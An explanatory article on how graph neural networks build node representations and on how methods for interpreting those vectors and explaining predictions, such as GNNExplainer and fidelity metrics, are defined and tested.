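# Interpreting and explaining node representations in graph neural networks, and testing the methods that do it

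## What is a node representation?

A graph is a set of nodes with edges linking pairs of them. The nodes might be papers linked by citations, or atoms linked by chemical bonds. Most machine-learning methods expect a fixed-length list of numbers as input, but graphs don't come in that form. Node representations, or embeddings, provide this input. Each is a vector, typically of a few dozen to a few hundred numbers, that a model assigns to one node. Another program can then use the vectors to predict a paper's field or recommend a product. Graph neural networks are one large family of models that produce these vectors. It is easy to measure how well the vectors serve a prediction, but much harder to find out what information about the graph they contain, because nobody can read it off the numbers.

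Suppose a graph has six nodes, *a* to *f*. Edges join *a*, *b* and *c* into one triangle and *d*, *e* and *f* into another, and a single edge from *c* to *d* connects the two. The adjacency matrix *A* records these edges in a six-by-six grid, with a 1 in row *u* and column *v* if an edge joins *u* and *v*, and a 0 otherwise. A node's degree is the number of its edges, which is also the sum of its row. Nodes may also have attributes, which are numbers describing what the node represents, and labels, which are categories that somebody may want to predict. If a node represents a paper, its attributes could record which words the paper contains, and its label could be the paper's field. In *Rethinking Node Representation Interpretation through Relation Coherence*, Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024) write such a graph as *G* = (*V*, *E*, *X*, *Y*), where *V* is the nodes, *E* the edges, *X* the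 attributes and *Y* the labels.

| Node | Neighbours | Degree | Invented vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *b*, *c* | 2 | (0, 0) |
| *b* | *a*, *c* | 2 | (0, 1) |
| *c* | *a*, *b*, *d* | 3 | (1, 0.5) |
| *d* | *c*, *e*, *f* | 3 | (3, 0.5) |
| *e* | *d*, *f* | 2 | (4, 0) |
| *f* | *d*, *e* | 2 | (4, 1) |

No model produced the vectors in the last column. They have two numbers each so that one can plot them on paper.

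### One layer of message passing

A graph neural network builds its vectors by message passing: it updates each node's vector from the vectors of the neighbours, and repeats the update a few times. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced a simple version, the graph convolutional network or GCN. One layer computes, for node *i*,

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i)\cup\{i\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\; h_j^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\Big)$$

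Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is node *i*'s vector after *l* layers, and the starting vector $h_i^{(0)}$ is usually the node's attributes. *N*(*i*) is the set of node *i*'s neighbours, including *i* itself, so $d_i$ is the node's degree plus one.

Follow the formula for node *c*. The layer collects four vectors, those of *a*, *b* and *d* and *c*'s own. Then it weights them. Counting themselves, *c* and *d* have four neighbours each and *a* and *b* have three, so the vectors of *a* and *b* get a weight of 1/√12, about 0.29, and those of *c* and *d* get 1/4. A neighbour with many links therefore counts for less than a neighbour with few. The layer adds up the weighted vectors and multiplies the sum by *W*, a matrix of trainable numbers that all nodes share. Last comes σ, a simple nonlinear function; a common choice, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. The output is *c*'s new vector. For all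 nodes at once Kipf and Welling write the same operation as

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\big(\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2} H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\big)$$

where *Ã* is the adjacency matrix with ones added on the diagonal and *D̃* is the diagonal matrix of the resulting degrees.

One layer moves information along one edge. After two layers, *a*'s vector depends on *d* but not on *f*, which is three edges away. More layers let the vector depend on more distant nodes, but adding them soon stops helping. On citation graphs, Kipf and Welling got their best results with two or three layers. They found that training with more than seven can become difficult without shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output.

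Information from a node's neighbours can make classification much more accurate. On Cora, a graph of citations between papers, a two-layer GCN classified 81.5% of the test papers correctly. Without the neighbour sum, the same network used only each paper's own words and classified 55.1% correctly.

### Random walks

*node2vec* (Grover and Leskovec, 2016) has no layers and does not use attributes. It starts random walks from every node and treats the resulting sequences of nodes as sentences. It then applies skip-gram, a language-processing technique that trains each word's vector to predict the words around it. The model's probability that node *n* appears near node *u* grows with the dot product of their vectors, so training increases the dot products of nodes that often appear close together in walks. Two parameters, *p* and *q*, control the walks. If a walk has just stepped from *a* to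 *c*, the probability of each possible next step is proportional to its weight: 1/*p* for returning to *a*, 1 for moving to *b*, which is a neighbour of *a*, and 1/*q* for moving to *d*, which is two edges from *a*. With *p* = 1, the walk crosses the bridge half the time if *q* = 0.5 and one time in five if *q* = 2. Setting both parameters to 1 gives the unbiased walks of an earlier method, DeepWalk. In their main experiments, Grover and Leskovec ran ten walks of length 80 from each node and trained vectors of 128 numbers.

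### Training with labels and without

The numbers in *W*, like the vectors of node2vec, are learned by training toward a target. In supervised training, the target comes from labels. Kipf and Welling turn each node's final output into class probabilities and adjust the weights to raise the probability of the correct class on the labelled nodes. For Cora, they used labels for 20 papers per class, 140 of the 2,708 papers, but the network also used the words and citations of the other papers. The vectors inside such a network are suited to predicting those classes, and training doesn't penalize the loss of information irrelevant to that task.

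Unsupervised training takes its target from the graph. Lin and colleagues describe two common types of objective. Reconstruction objectives place connected nodes near each other, while contrastive objectives pull nodes with the same attributes together and push the others apart. Practitioners train the model once, store the vectors, and feed them to a separate small model for each downstream task, such as classifying nodes or predicting missing links. Grover and Leskovec write that supervised training gives good accuracy on its task but takes more computing time, and that a well-chosen unsupervised objective comes close to that accuracy and produces vectors that can be used for other tasks.

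The line between the two is not sharp. Grover and Leskovec chose *p* and *q* with the help of labels on a tenth of the data, and call node2vec semi-supervised. The architecture doesn't determine which kind a representation is either, since Lin and colleagues train GCNs without labels, to reconstruct the graph. Some of the structure in the vectors doesn't need training. Kipf and Welling ran a three-layer GCN with random weights on a network of 34 karate club members and got vectors comparable to DeepWalk's. They checked this with a plot of one representative run, which shows that the neighbour sums alone can carry community structure into the vectors but gives little evidence of how reliably they do.

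Neither way of training gives the individual coordinates a meaning. This is clearest in node2vec, whose objective depends on the vectors only through their dot products. Rotating all the vectors about the origin leaves those products unchanged, so the rotated vectors fit the walks equally well, though their coordinates differ. In the invented vectors above, the first coordinate happens to separate the left triangle from the right one, but after a 90-degree rotation the second coordinate separates them instead. Papanikou and Pitoura (2026), in *TACENR*, argue that such methods are hard to interpret because the dimensions don't correspond to structures in the graph, though a single coordinate may still track a concept in a particular model.

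### Proximity, structural role and attributes

Rotating the vectors does not change which nodes lie close together, so closeness is the more promising place to look for content. According to Papanikou and Pitoura, nodes whose vectors are close may be near each other in the graph, have similar structural roles, or have similar attributes. Lin and colleagues express all such similarities as node relations, each of which assigns every pair of nodes a similarity between 0 and 1.

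Nodes with the same role can be far apart, as *a* and *f* are. Each has degree 2, belongs to one triangle, and has one neighbour at an end of the bridge. Their roles are identical because swapping the two triangles leaves the graph looking the same, with *f* where *a* was. But they are three edges apart, the greatest distance between any two nodes in this graph. The invented vectors follow proximity, placing *a* at distance 1 from *b* and about 4.1 from *f*. Vectors that followed role would place *a*, *b*, *e* and *f* at one point and *c* and *d* at another.

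Airports are a common real-world example, used in the *Tutorial on NLP-Inspired Network Embedding* (2019). Two hubs can be many hops apart and still have similar structure around them. In *On Proximity and Structural Role-based Embeddings in Networks*, Rossi, Jin and colleagues (2019) describe this distinction as one between communities and roles. A community is a set of nodes with more connections inside the set than outside. A role is a set of nodes that are structurally more similar to each other than to the rest, even if they are in disconnected parts of a graph or in different graphs. Roles can therefore carry over from one network to another, unlike communities.

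*struc2vec* (Ribeiro, Saverese and Figueiredo, 2017) introduced a method that captures only nodes' roles. It compares two nodes ring by ring, listing the degrees in each ring in order. The first ring is the node itself, the second is its neighbours, the third is the nodes two edges away, and so on. For *a* the lists are 2; then 2 and 3; then 3; then 2 and 2. The lists for *f* are the same, so the structural distance between the two nodes is zero. The method compares degrees by their ratio, so degrees 1 and 2 count as far more different than 101 and 102. It then builds a new graph in which strong edges join nodes with similar rings, so *a* and *f* are close together, and runs its random walks on that graph.

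These researchers disagree about whether node2vec can capture roles too. Grover and Leskovec say it can, and demonstrate this on a network of the 77 characters of *Les Misérables*, with edges between characters who appear together. With *q* = 0.5, the vectors fell into clusters that match the novel's subplots. With *q* = 2, one cluster held characters who bridge subplots and another held mostly peripheral characters. Ribeiro and colleagues object that two nodes never share a context if they are further apart than skip-gram's window of steps, however similar their surroundings. Rossi and colleagues argue from a formal analysis that all methods built on ordinary random walks, including node2vec, yield proximity-based vectors. The objection looks right for large graphs, because skip-gram predicts which particular nodes are nearby, and two distant hubs have different nodes nearby. The *Les Misérables*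 network can't settle the matter, since most of its characters are probably within a few steps of each other, and the roles are Grover and Leskovec's own interpretation of the coloured clusters. *A Systematic Evaluation Protocol of Graph-Derived Signals for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) still lists DeepWalk and node2vec under proximity and struc2vec under roles.

Rossi and colleagues also put the GCN on the proximity side, because it spreads features between neighbours, but what its vectors reflect depends on the input. If every node of the six-node graph starts with the same single number, 1, the weighted sum in the first layer is 0.96 for *a*, *b*, *e* and *f* and 1.08 for *c* and *d*. These sums group the nodes by role, and further layers cannot distinguish *a* from *f*, whatever their weights. If each node instead starts with a vector that marks only its own identity, as Kipf and Welling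 did for the karate club, then after one layer *a*'s sum combines the vectors of *a*, *b* and *c*, while *f*'s combines those of *d*, *e* and *f*, so the two sums have nothing in common. A model's name is therefore weak evidence of whether its vectors reflect proximity or role.

A GCN usually takes node attributes as its starting vectors, whereas node2vec doesn't use attributes at all, so its vectors can agree with them only where neighbours happen to share them. In many networks, linked nodes do tend to be alike, which is called homophily. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of blogs, which link more readily to blogs of the same political leaning. In such a graph, closeness in the graph and similarity of attributes largely coincide, so vectors that reflect one will also seem to reflect the other.

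### The graphs that keep coming back

Six real graphs recur in this research. The descriptions and counts here are those of Lin and colleagues.

| Graph | What it contains | Labels | Nodes | Attributes per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Papers and the citations between them | 7 research areas | 2,708 | 1,433 |
| CiteSeer | Papers and the citations between them | 6 research areas | 3,327 | 3,703 |
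| USA | Airports and the routes between them | 4 levels of activity | 1,190 | none |
| Brazil | Airports and the routes between them | 4 levels of activity | 131 | none |
| Photo | Amazon products that customers often buy together | 8 product categories | 7,650 | 745 |
| Computers | Amazon products that customers often buy together | 10 product categories | 13,752 | 767 |

Papers report different edge counts for the same graph. Kipf and Welling give 5,429 edges for Cora, while Lin and colleagues give 10,556, apparently because they count most edges once in each direction.

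The choice of graph matters to any claim about representations. Papanikou and Pitoura put Cora's homophily at 0.8, where 1 would mean that every link joins papers of the same class, so vectors that reflect proximity will predict its labels well. An airport's level of activity depends more on its role in the network than on proximity, which is why Ribeiro and colleagues tested struc2vec on air-traffic networks.

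BA-Shapes is a synthetic graph. Its base is a Barabási–Albert graph, a random network in which a few nodes have very many links and most have few. Small five-node "houses", each with a top, a middle and a bottom, are attached to the base. Because the graph is generated, the role of every node is known, unlike in Cora.

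## How does interpreting a representation differ from explaining a prediction?

Suppose a GCN sorts the papers in Cora by research area and assigns one to genetic algorithms. The paper's author might ask why the model chose that area. An analyst who wants to reuse the model's vectors elsewhere would ask what the vectors contain, which doesn't depend on there being a classifier. Lin and colleagues call the answer to the author's question an explanation and the answer to the analyst's an interpretation. Other researchers use the two words differently, so the same method can be listed under explainability in one survey and interpretability in another.

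### Where the definitions come from

Lin and colleagues take the distinction partly from *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2018), a tutorial on neural networks in general. In the tutorial, an interpretation is a mapping from an abstract concept, such as a predicted class, into a domain that a person can understand. Images and texts are such domains because people can look at them or read them, but word embeddings and undocumented input features are not. An explanation is the set of features in an understandable domain that contributed to a decision about one example. It is usually a list of relevance scores, one for each input feature, with zeros for the irrelevant ones.

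Both definitions are easiest to follow with an image classifier. To interpret a class $\omega_c$, one can search for the image *x* that maximizes

$$\log p(\omega_c \mid x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$$

where *p* is the probability that the network assigns to the class and the second term keeps the pixel values small. The result is a prototype, an artificial image that the network places in the class with great confidence. An explanation starts from a real photograph instead. If the network finds evidence for the class "boat", the explanation is a heatmap of the pixels that supplied the evidence.

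Montavon and colleagues define both interpretation and explanation in terms of a predicted class. They deliberately leave out the network's internal representations, so anyone who applies their definitions to node vectors has to extend them. In the textbook chapter *Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks*, Liu, Feng and Hu adopt the same definition of interpretation but let "concept" include the meaning of a latent dimension (one coordinate in a vector). They also describe a group of methods, "representation interpretation", that study how a model represents data internally, and note that this group has no unified definition.

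Lin and colleagues extend interpretation to mean making a model's output structures, such as node representations, understandable, while explanation connects features and parameters to a specific decision. Montavon and colleagues mention vector spaces only as an example of what people can't read, and their mapping ends in pixels or words. Lin and colleagues map the vector space to relations such as the shortest-path distance between two nodes. The extension is reasonable, since both mappings lead from something unreadable to something readable. But the original definition gives little guidance on what a good interpretation of a node's vector would look like.

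### The rival usage

Other researchers reserve "interpretable" for transparent models. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practices, and that people should design interpretable models instead. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, make a similar distinction for graph models. A decision tree is interpretable in their sense because the model itself shows how it reaches its predictions. An explainable model is still a black box, but techniques applied afterwards may make its predictions understandable.

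Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that some studies treat the words as synonyms, and hope the field will settle on one usage. *Graph Neural Networks Intersect Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2022) repeats their distinction. A later survey with the same main title as theirs, *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), describes interpretability as translating human knowledge into models, and explainability as translating black-box models into human knowledge. In this usage, the prototype of a boat would fall under explainability, although Montavon and colleagues call it an interpretation.

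Researchers don't use "interpretation" and "explanation" consistently. Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, count transparent models as one source of explanations and call them "self-interpretable". *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2022) calls them "self-explainable". Khan and Mobaraki, in *Interpretability Methods for Graph Neural Networks*, use "interpretability methods" for the after-the-fact methods that Yuan and colleagues call explanation techniques. Liu and colleagues try to distinguish the two terms, but they associate "interpretation" both with a broad range of accounts and with transparent models.

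Researchers who study node representations mix the words "interpretation" and "explanation" too. *DINE* (Piaggesi, Khosla and colleagues, 2023) matches each dimension to a subgraph and calls that subgraph the dimension's interpretation, meaning and explanation. Papanikou and Pitoura call TACENR's account of a node's whole vector an "explanation". *Interpreting node embedding with text-labeled graphs* (Serra, Xu and colleagues, 2021) divides the interpretability of node vectors into what the vectors mean and why a method produced them, and labels both as kinds of explanation.

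This can mislead a reader about what a method achieves. Lin and colleagues' method, NCI, scores how well the distances between vectors reflect a chosen relation. A high score doesn't make a GCN more interpretable in Rudin's sense, because scoring the vectors doesn't change the model's layers or weights.

### Two questions in place of two words

It is clearer to classify methods by what they account for (a prediction or a representation) and the terms they use (parts of a particular input or general patterns and concepts). This gives four combinations.

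| | In terms of parts of this input | In terms of general patterns or concepts |
|---|---|---|
| **A prediction** | GNNExplainer: a few edges and attributes that preserve the prediction for one node | XGNN: an artificial graph that the model assigns to a class with a high score |
| **A representation** | UNR-Explainer: the edges that most influence a node's position among the other vectors | NCI: scores for how well distances between vectors reflect relations between nodes |

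Parts of this grid come from the works above, though none of them uses it. Papanikou and Pitoura sort 15 entries in a table of methods by whether they account for a label, a single dimension or a whole representation. Ten account for labels, which suggests that researchers have worked mostly on those. The grid's columns are close to Yuan and colleagues' distinction between instance-level methods, which account for the result on one input, and model-level methods, which describe a model's general behaviour.

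XGNN is the graph version of the boat prototype, for models that classify whole graphs. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the method starts from a randomly chosen node and adds edges one at a time. A second graph neural network chooses the two ends of each edge, and is rewarded when the edge raises the target model's score for the class and keeps the graph valid. The resulting patterns don't depend on any particular input, but Yuan and colleagues warn that people may not be able to understand them and that they may not even exist in the real world.

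Montavon and colleagues' terms both belong in the top row, with "explanation" on the left and "interpretation" on the right. Lin and colleagues keep "explanation" in the top left but move "interpretation" to the bottom right. Neither of Lin and colleagues' terms fits UNR-Explainer, because it accounts for a vector rather than a decision and uses edges rather than concepts. "Representation explainer" is a suitable name for methods of this type.

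### One Cora paper, two answers

Suppose a two-layer GCN has classified an imaginary paper *p* in Cora under genetic algorithms. The prediction can depend only on papers within two citation links of *p*, the words in them and the links themselves. GNNExplainer would look for a small subset of these links and words that is enough to preserve the prediction. It might return two of *p*'s citation links and the attributes for the words "crossover" and "mutation". The paper's author can check whether these are sensible reasons for the classification.

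This works only if someone knows which word each attribute represents. If a copy of the data numbered the attributes without listing the words, an explanation might consist of attributes 12 and 907. By Montavon and colleagues' standard, that would not be an explanation, because the input isn't in a domain people can read.

To interpret the vectors, the analyst compares *p* with other papers. Suppose each paper contains 16 of the listed words, and *p* shares eight of them with paper *q* and two with paper *r*. Lin and colleagues measure the similarity of two nodes' attributes by the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 8/16 = 0.5 for *q* and 2/16 = 0.125 for *r*. If the vectors reflect similarity of words, *q*'s vector should be closer to *p*'s than *r*'s is. One comparison proves little, so the analyst repeats it for many papers and for other relations, such as closeness in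 the citation graph. The scores might be 0.7 for similar words and 0.3 for similar numbers of citations (both figures are invented).

GNNExplainer's answer concerns *p* and would be different for another paper. The scores describe the whole set of vectors, and only a few of the comparisons behind them involve *p*. The scores don't explain the classification to the author, and the analyst can't tell from GNNExplainer's two words and two links whether the vectors would be useful for another task.

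### Why neither answer yields the other

A small invented example shows that this is more than a matter of detail. Each person in a social network has two attributes: $x_1$ counts the concerts they attend, and $x_2$ counts their visits to a place of worship. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the person's vector copy the attributes, so that $z_1 = x_1$ and $z_2 = x_2$. A concert recommender then gives each person the score $f = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2$. Sensitivity analysis, one of the simplest explanation methods, measures an attribute's importance by the squared gradient of the score:

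$$R_i = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 = w_i^2$$

| Vector | Weights ($w_1$, $w_2$) | Explanation ($R_1$, $R_2$) | Does the vector contain religious practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ($x_1$, $x_2$) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Yes |
| ($x_1$, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | No |
| ($x_1$, $x_2$) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | Yes |

With weights of 1 and 0, the recommender ignores religious practice, so the explanation is correct and is the same whether or not the vector contains that attribute. But anyone who obtains the original vectors can read the sensitive trait from them, and no explanation of the recommendations would reveal this. Changing the weights to 0 and 1 reverses the explanation but leaves the vectors unchanged, so any method that scores only the vectors must give the same result for both recommenders.

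A real classifier rarely ignores a coordinate completely, so a trace of the trait should appear in the explanation, but it may be very small. With weights of 1 and 0.1, the importance scores are 1 and 0.01, and a list of the most important attributes would omit religious practice. One could instead train a second model to predict the trait from the vectors and explain that model's predictions, but its accuracy would already be the evidence that the vectors contain the trait, without any explanations. Such a model is a probe, which is a method for interpreting representations.

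Piaggesi and colleagues describe a related problem with classifiers that take node vectors as input. Explaining a prediction in terms of that input gives a list of coordinates, which people can't interpret. Tracing the prediction back to nodes and edges makes the explanation readable for that prediction, but doesn't show what a coordinate means across the whole graph. There is also no prediction to explain if nobody has trained a classifier yet.

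Explanations of a prediction and interpretations of a vector do constrain each other. If a change in concert attendance changes the score, and the recommender receives only the vector, then the vector must contain some information about concert attendance. So a recommender can't use a trait that is entirely absent from its input, but interpretation methods rarely establish that a trait is absent. Suppose the second coordinate is 0.01 for people who practise a religion and 0 for everyone else, while the first ranges from 0 to 1. Religious practice then hardly affects the distances between vectors, so a method based on distances would rate it as unimportant. But if a recommender gave the first coordinate a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 100, its score would depend entirely on religious practice.

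Lin and colleagues' results also give reason for caution about high scores. For each graph, they compared five models and correlated how well the models' distances reflected links with how well their vectors predicted links. They treat a higher coefficient as a sign that a relation is more important for the task. The correlation, which one would expect to be strongly positive, was 0.99 on the Photo graph but −0.63 on Cora, where the models that reflected links better tended to predict them worse. With only five models, a correlation of −0.63 could easily be due to chance, and even a reliable correlation between models wouldn't reveal which information a particular classifier uses.

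### Cases on the border

Montavon and colleagues consider adding a penalty for a prototype's distance from a chosen example. As the penalty grows, the prototype moves toward the example until the two coincide, at which point the prototype contains no new information. They then ask which features make the example representative of its class, instead of what a good prototype would be. Making a general account more and more specific therefore eventually returns the example itself, and explaining the example requires asking a different question.

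The columns are imperfect because they combine how many nodes an account covers with what vocabulary it uses. GNNExplainer and NCI are easy to separate because they differ in both respects. Serra and colleagues, however, describe one person's vector in general terms, so a user in a network of restaurant reviews might get a phrase such as "visiting with family". TACENR also covers one node at a time, and uses general properties such as degree alongside the node's own attributes. DINE does the opposite, since its account of a dimension covers the whole graph but consists of particular edges. Piaggesi and colleagues then compare those edges with the graph's communities, which are a general concept. The vocabulary itself can also be ambiguous. The word "crossover", for example, is both part of one paper's input and a concept that people understand. It is better to state the coverage and vocabulary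 of such methods separately than to force the methods into a column.

An account of a vector can differ from an account of a prediction even when both consist of attributes. In the concert example, both attributes shape a person's vector, but only concert attendance shapes the score, because the recommender gives it a weight of 1 and religious practice a weight of 0. TACENR's version for supervised models nearly removes this difference. It measures similarity between vectors after giving more weight to the coordinates that raise the probability of the predicted class. For the concert recommender, the coordinate for religious practice would get a weight of zero and drop out of the account. The result describes the representation only as one classifier uses it, so it can't be used to check what else the vectors contain.

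The boundary between representation and prediction can also be a matter of choice. Using a separate model for the task, as Lin and colleagues do, fixes the boundary. A GCN trained directly on Cora's labels has no such boundary, because its last layer gives each paper seven numbers that are both its vector and its prediction. TAGE, a method that Papanikou and Pitoura describe, divides such a model into a representation part and a task part and provides an explainer for each. One finds the subgraph that influences the vector, and the other scores how much each coordinate matters to the task. For a jointly trained model, a claim about "the representation" is incomplete unless it specifies the layer and whether the explanation includes the classifier above it.

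## How are explanations of predictions checked, and how far can the checks be trusted?

An explanation can look sensible but highlight the wrong parts of the input. Researchers mainly check for this by planting a pattern in an artificial graph and seeing whether the explainer finds it, or by removing parts of the input and measuring how the model's output changes. GNNExplainer is a convenient example for both checks because several later papers use it as their benchmark.

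### From a prediction to a mask

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, wrote that no methods for explaining graph neural networks existed yet. Their method explains one prediction of a trained network by keeping the network's weights fixed and training a mask, which gives each edge that can affect the prediction a value from 0 to 1. The value is the fraction of the edge's message that is passed on, so an edge with a value of 0.4 passes on 40% of its message. A mask that allows values between 0 and 1 is called a soft mask. The method also selects a small subset of the node attributes.

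As Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, summarize it, the method looks for the subgraph that shares the most information with the prediction. If *Y* is the prediction, $G_S$ the subgraph and $X_S$ the selected attributes, the quantity to maximize is

$$I\big(Y;(G_S,X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H\big(Y \mid G_S, X_S\big)$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. The network is fixed, so *H*(*Y*) is constant and the method only has to minimize the second term. If the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the masked graph, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If another mask leads to probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit, so the first mask is better by this measure. But entropy is also low when the network gives a high probability to the wrong class. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro,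 Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) says that in practice GNNExplainer learns a mask that preserves the original prediction, with a penalty on the mask's size. Without the penalty, keeping every edge would usually be a good solution.

In an invented example, the output for the top node of a house in BA-Shapes might be 0.93 and 0.91 for the two roof edges, 0.88 for the edge between the two middle nodes, and lower scores for a few dozen other edges. These scores need a cut-off. A house has six edges, so researchers testing on BA-Shapes keep the six highest-scoring edges.

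### Finding the planted house

The test treats the house as the correct explanation for every node in it and compares the high-scoring edges with the house's edges. The quantitative evaluations in the papers that introduced GNNExplainer and the later PGExplainer relied on planted answers like this.

Himmelhuber and colleagues questioned whether the house is the correct explanation. They gave a three-layer GCN only part of the graph and measured the entropy of its predictions. For middle nodes, the entropy was 0.96 with the house alone and 0.93 with everything within the network's reach. For top nodes, it was 1.21 with the house and 1.25 with only the node itself, so the house hardly helped. For the left middle node, the top triangle or the bottom square was enough for a correct prediction in nearly all cases. An explainer that returned the triangle would score lower than one that returned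 the house, even though the triangle might be closer to what the network uses.

A mismatch can therefore mean that the explainer failed or that the network learned something other than the planted motif. For example, *GNNInterpreter* (2022) presents a method that generates a typical graph for each class. The generated graphs matched the planted motif exactly for two classes, but not for two others. The paper warns that, in such cases, the network may be relying on partly correct features. That is plausible, but it assumes that the explainer is right, which the motif test is supposed to establish.

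The choice of metric matters too. Many papers report ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen house edge gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other edge. Suppose there are six house edges and 500 others, and ten of the others score higher than every house edge while the rest score lower. The ROC AUC is 490/500, or 0.98, yet none of the six top-ranked edges belongs to the house. PR AUC is stricter because it depends on how many of the high-scoring edges are correct. Himmelhuber and colleagues computed both metrics for GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes, along with recall, the share of the house's edges that the explanation includes.

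| Node explained | ROC AUC | PR AUC | Recall with 6 edges kept | Recall with 20 edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Middle | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Bottom | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

Keeping 20 edges raises recall, but at least 14 of them must then lie outside the house. Keeping six helps the explainer by using the size of the correct answer, which nobody knows outside an artificial dataset. The six-edge explanations also often failed to preserve the prediction they were meant to explain. When Himmelhuber and colleagues fed them back into the network, 66% of those for top nodes produced a different class from the original prediction, compared with 19% over the whole dataset.

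### Removing the explanation, or keeping it alone

Fidelity doesn't require a known answer. Let *G* be the input, *R* the explanation, ŷ the class that the model originally predicted and *p* the probability that it assigns to that class. Then

$$\text{Fid}^{+} = \big|\,p(\hat y \mid G) - p(\hat y \mid G \setminus R)\,\big| \qquad\qquad \text{Fid}^{-} = \big|\,p(\hat y \mid G) - p(\hat y \mid R)\,\big|$$

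Fid+ is the change in the predicted probability after removing the explanation, and should be large if the explanation was necessary for the prediction. Fid− is the change after removing everything else, and should be small if the explanation was sufficient. For example, the model might have given "genetic algorithms" a probability of 0.90 for the Cora paper for which GNNExplainer returned two citation links and two words. If the probability is 0.35 without those links and words, Fid+ is 0.55, which would be a good score. If it is 0.85 with only those links and words, Fid− is 0.05, which would also be good.

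Fid+ and Fid− can also disagree about a correct explanation. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra et al., 2025) considers a classifier that outputs "yes" if a graph has at least one edge. The six-node graph of two triangles and a bridge has seven edges. The edge from *a* to *b* is enough for a "yes", so its Fid− is 0, the best possible score. Removing that edge leaves six others and the output is still "yes", so its Fid+ is also 0, the worst possible score.

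The same example shows a more basic limit, which is that classifiers with different rules can have the same smallest explanation. A second classifier outputs "yes" if no node is isolated. A single edge with its two end nodes satisfies this rule too, so the smallest explanation of a "yes" is one edge for both classifiers. Azzolin and colleagues show that smallest explanations work better when the rule is that some motif is present. Adding more of the graph then can't undo the prediction, whereas adding one isolated node to the edge *a*–*b* reverses the second classifier's output.

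### Graphs the model has never seen

Removing parts of a graph often produces one unlike anything in the training data. For example, a molecule may be chemically impossible without the bonds in an explanation. If the model's output falls when those bonds are removed, it could be because they mattered to the prediction or because the remaining graph is unlike the training data. Fid− has the same weakness, since a six-edge fragment on its own is also unlike the training graphs.

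For years, most researchers did not account for the shift in distribution. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) lists the checks used in 19 earlier papers. Sixteen of those papers measured sufficiency, and 14 of the 16 did so without accounting for the shift. One of the 14 is *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Santin and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of 12 explainers on eight architectures and six datasets.

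Three repairs address the problem:

- GInX-Eval, which Amara and colleagues proposed in 2023, retrains the model on the altered graphs, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. But the score then describes the retrained model. If another part of the graph also predicts the class, the new model can learn to use that part, and its accuracy may barely fall even if the original model depended on the deleted edges.
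- Robust Fidelity (Zheng and colleagues, 2024) deletes a random subset of edges many times instead of deleting all of them at once. If each of six edges has a 30% chance of deletion, about two disappear in an average draw, and the graph stays closer to the original.
- F-Fidelity, a later method from the same group, adds fine-tuning, so that the model has some training on graphs with missing parts before the scoring starts. Fine-tuning changes the model less than retraining does, but the model being scored is still not quite the one that made the prediction.

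Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, propose a different test. They train a new network to focus on the nodes that an explainer selects, then test it on graphs that differ from the training set, such as heavier molecules. The explainer's score is the percentage gain over a network trained without this guidance, so a rise in accuracy from 0.60 to 0.66 would count as 10%. They trained and evaluated 11,200 models. Unlike fidelity, this test measures whether the selected nodes determine the label in the real world. If a model relies on a shortcut, a correct explanation identifies that shortcut and should therefore score badly.

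### Metrics that can't stand in for each other

Fid− and Robust Fidelity are both meant to measure sufficiency, but they change the graph in different ways. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows that each existing metric can be defined by which changes to the graph it allows and how it measures the resulting change in output. The paper also proves that, for some models and graphs, two choices of allowed changes can give scores at opposite ends of the scale.

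They also scored explanations from three models, LECI, GSAT and CIGA, on an artificial dataset. When they replaced the rest of each graph with material from another graph and also deleted random edges, LECI scored 81, GSAT 78 and CIGA 65. When they only deleted a fixed number of edges, GSAT scored 84, LECI 82 and CIGA 73. The standard deviations over five runs were between 1 and 7 points, so the change in which model scored highest could be noise. The proof is better evidence, though it shows only that large disagreements are possible, not how common they are.

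Neither Fid+ nor RFid+, the necessity version of Robust Fidelity, penalizes an explanation for including irrelevant edges. Suppose a one-layer network classifies the node at the end of a path of ten nodes. Only the edge to its neighbour can affect the prediction, so a good explanation contains just that edge, and a poor one contains all nine. Fid+ gives both the same score because deleting either explanation leaves the end node with only its own attributes. RFid+ deletes each edge in the explanation with a fixed probability, so the important edge is equally likely to be deleted in both cases.

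Azzolin and colleagues suggest deleting a fixed number of the explanation's edges instead. If that number is one, a random deletion always removes the important edge from the short explanation but removes it from the long one only one time in nine. They tested this on GSAT by enlarging its explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%. RFid+ rose only from 18 to 21, while the corrected score fell from 54 to 34.

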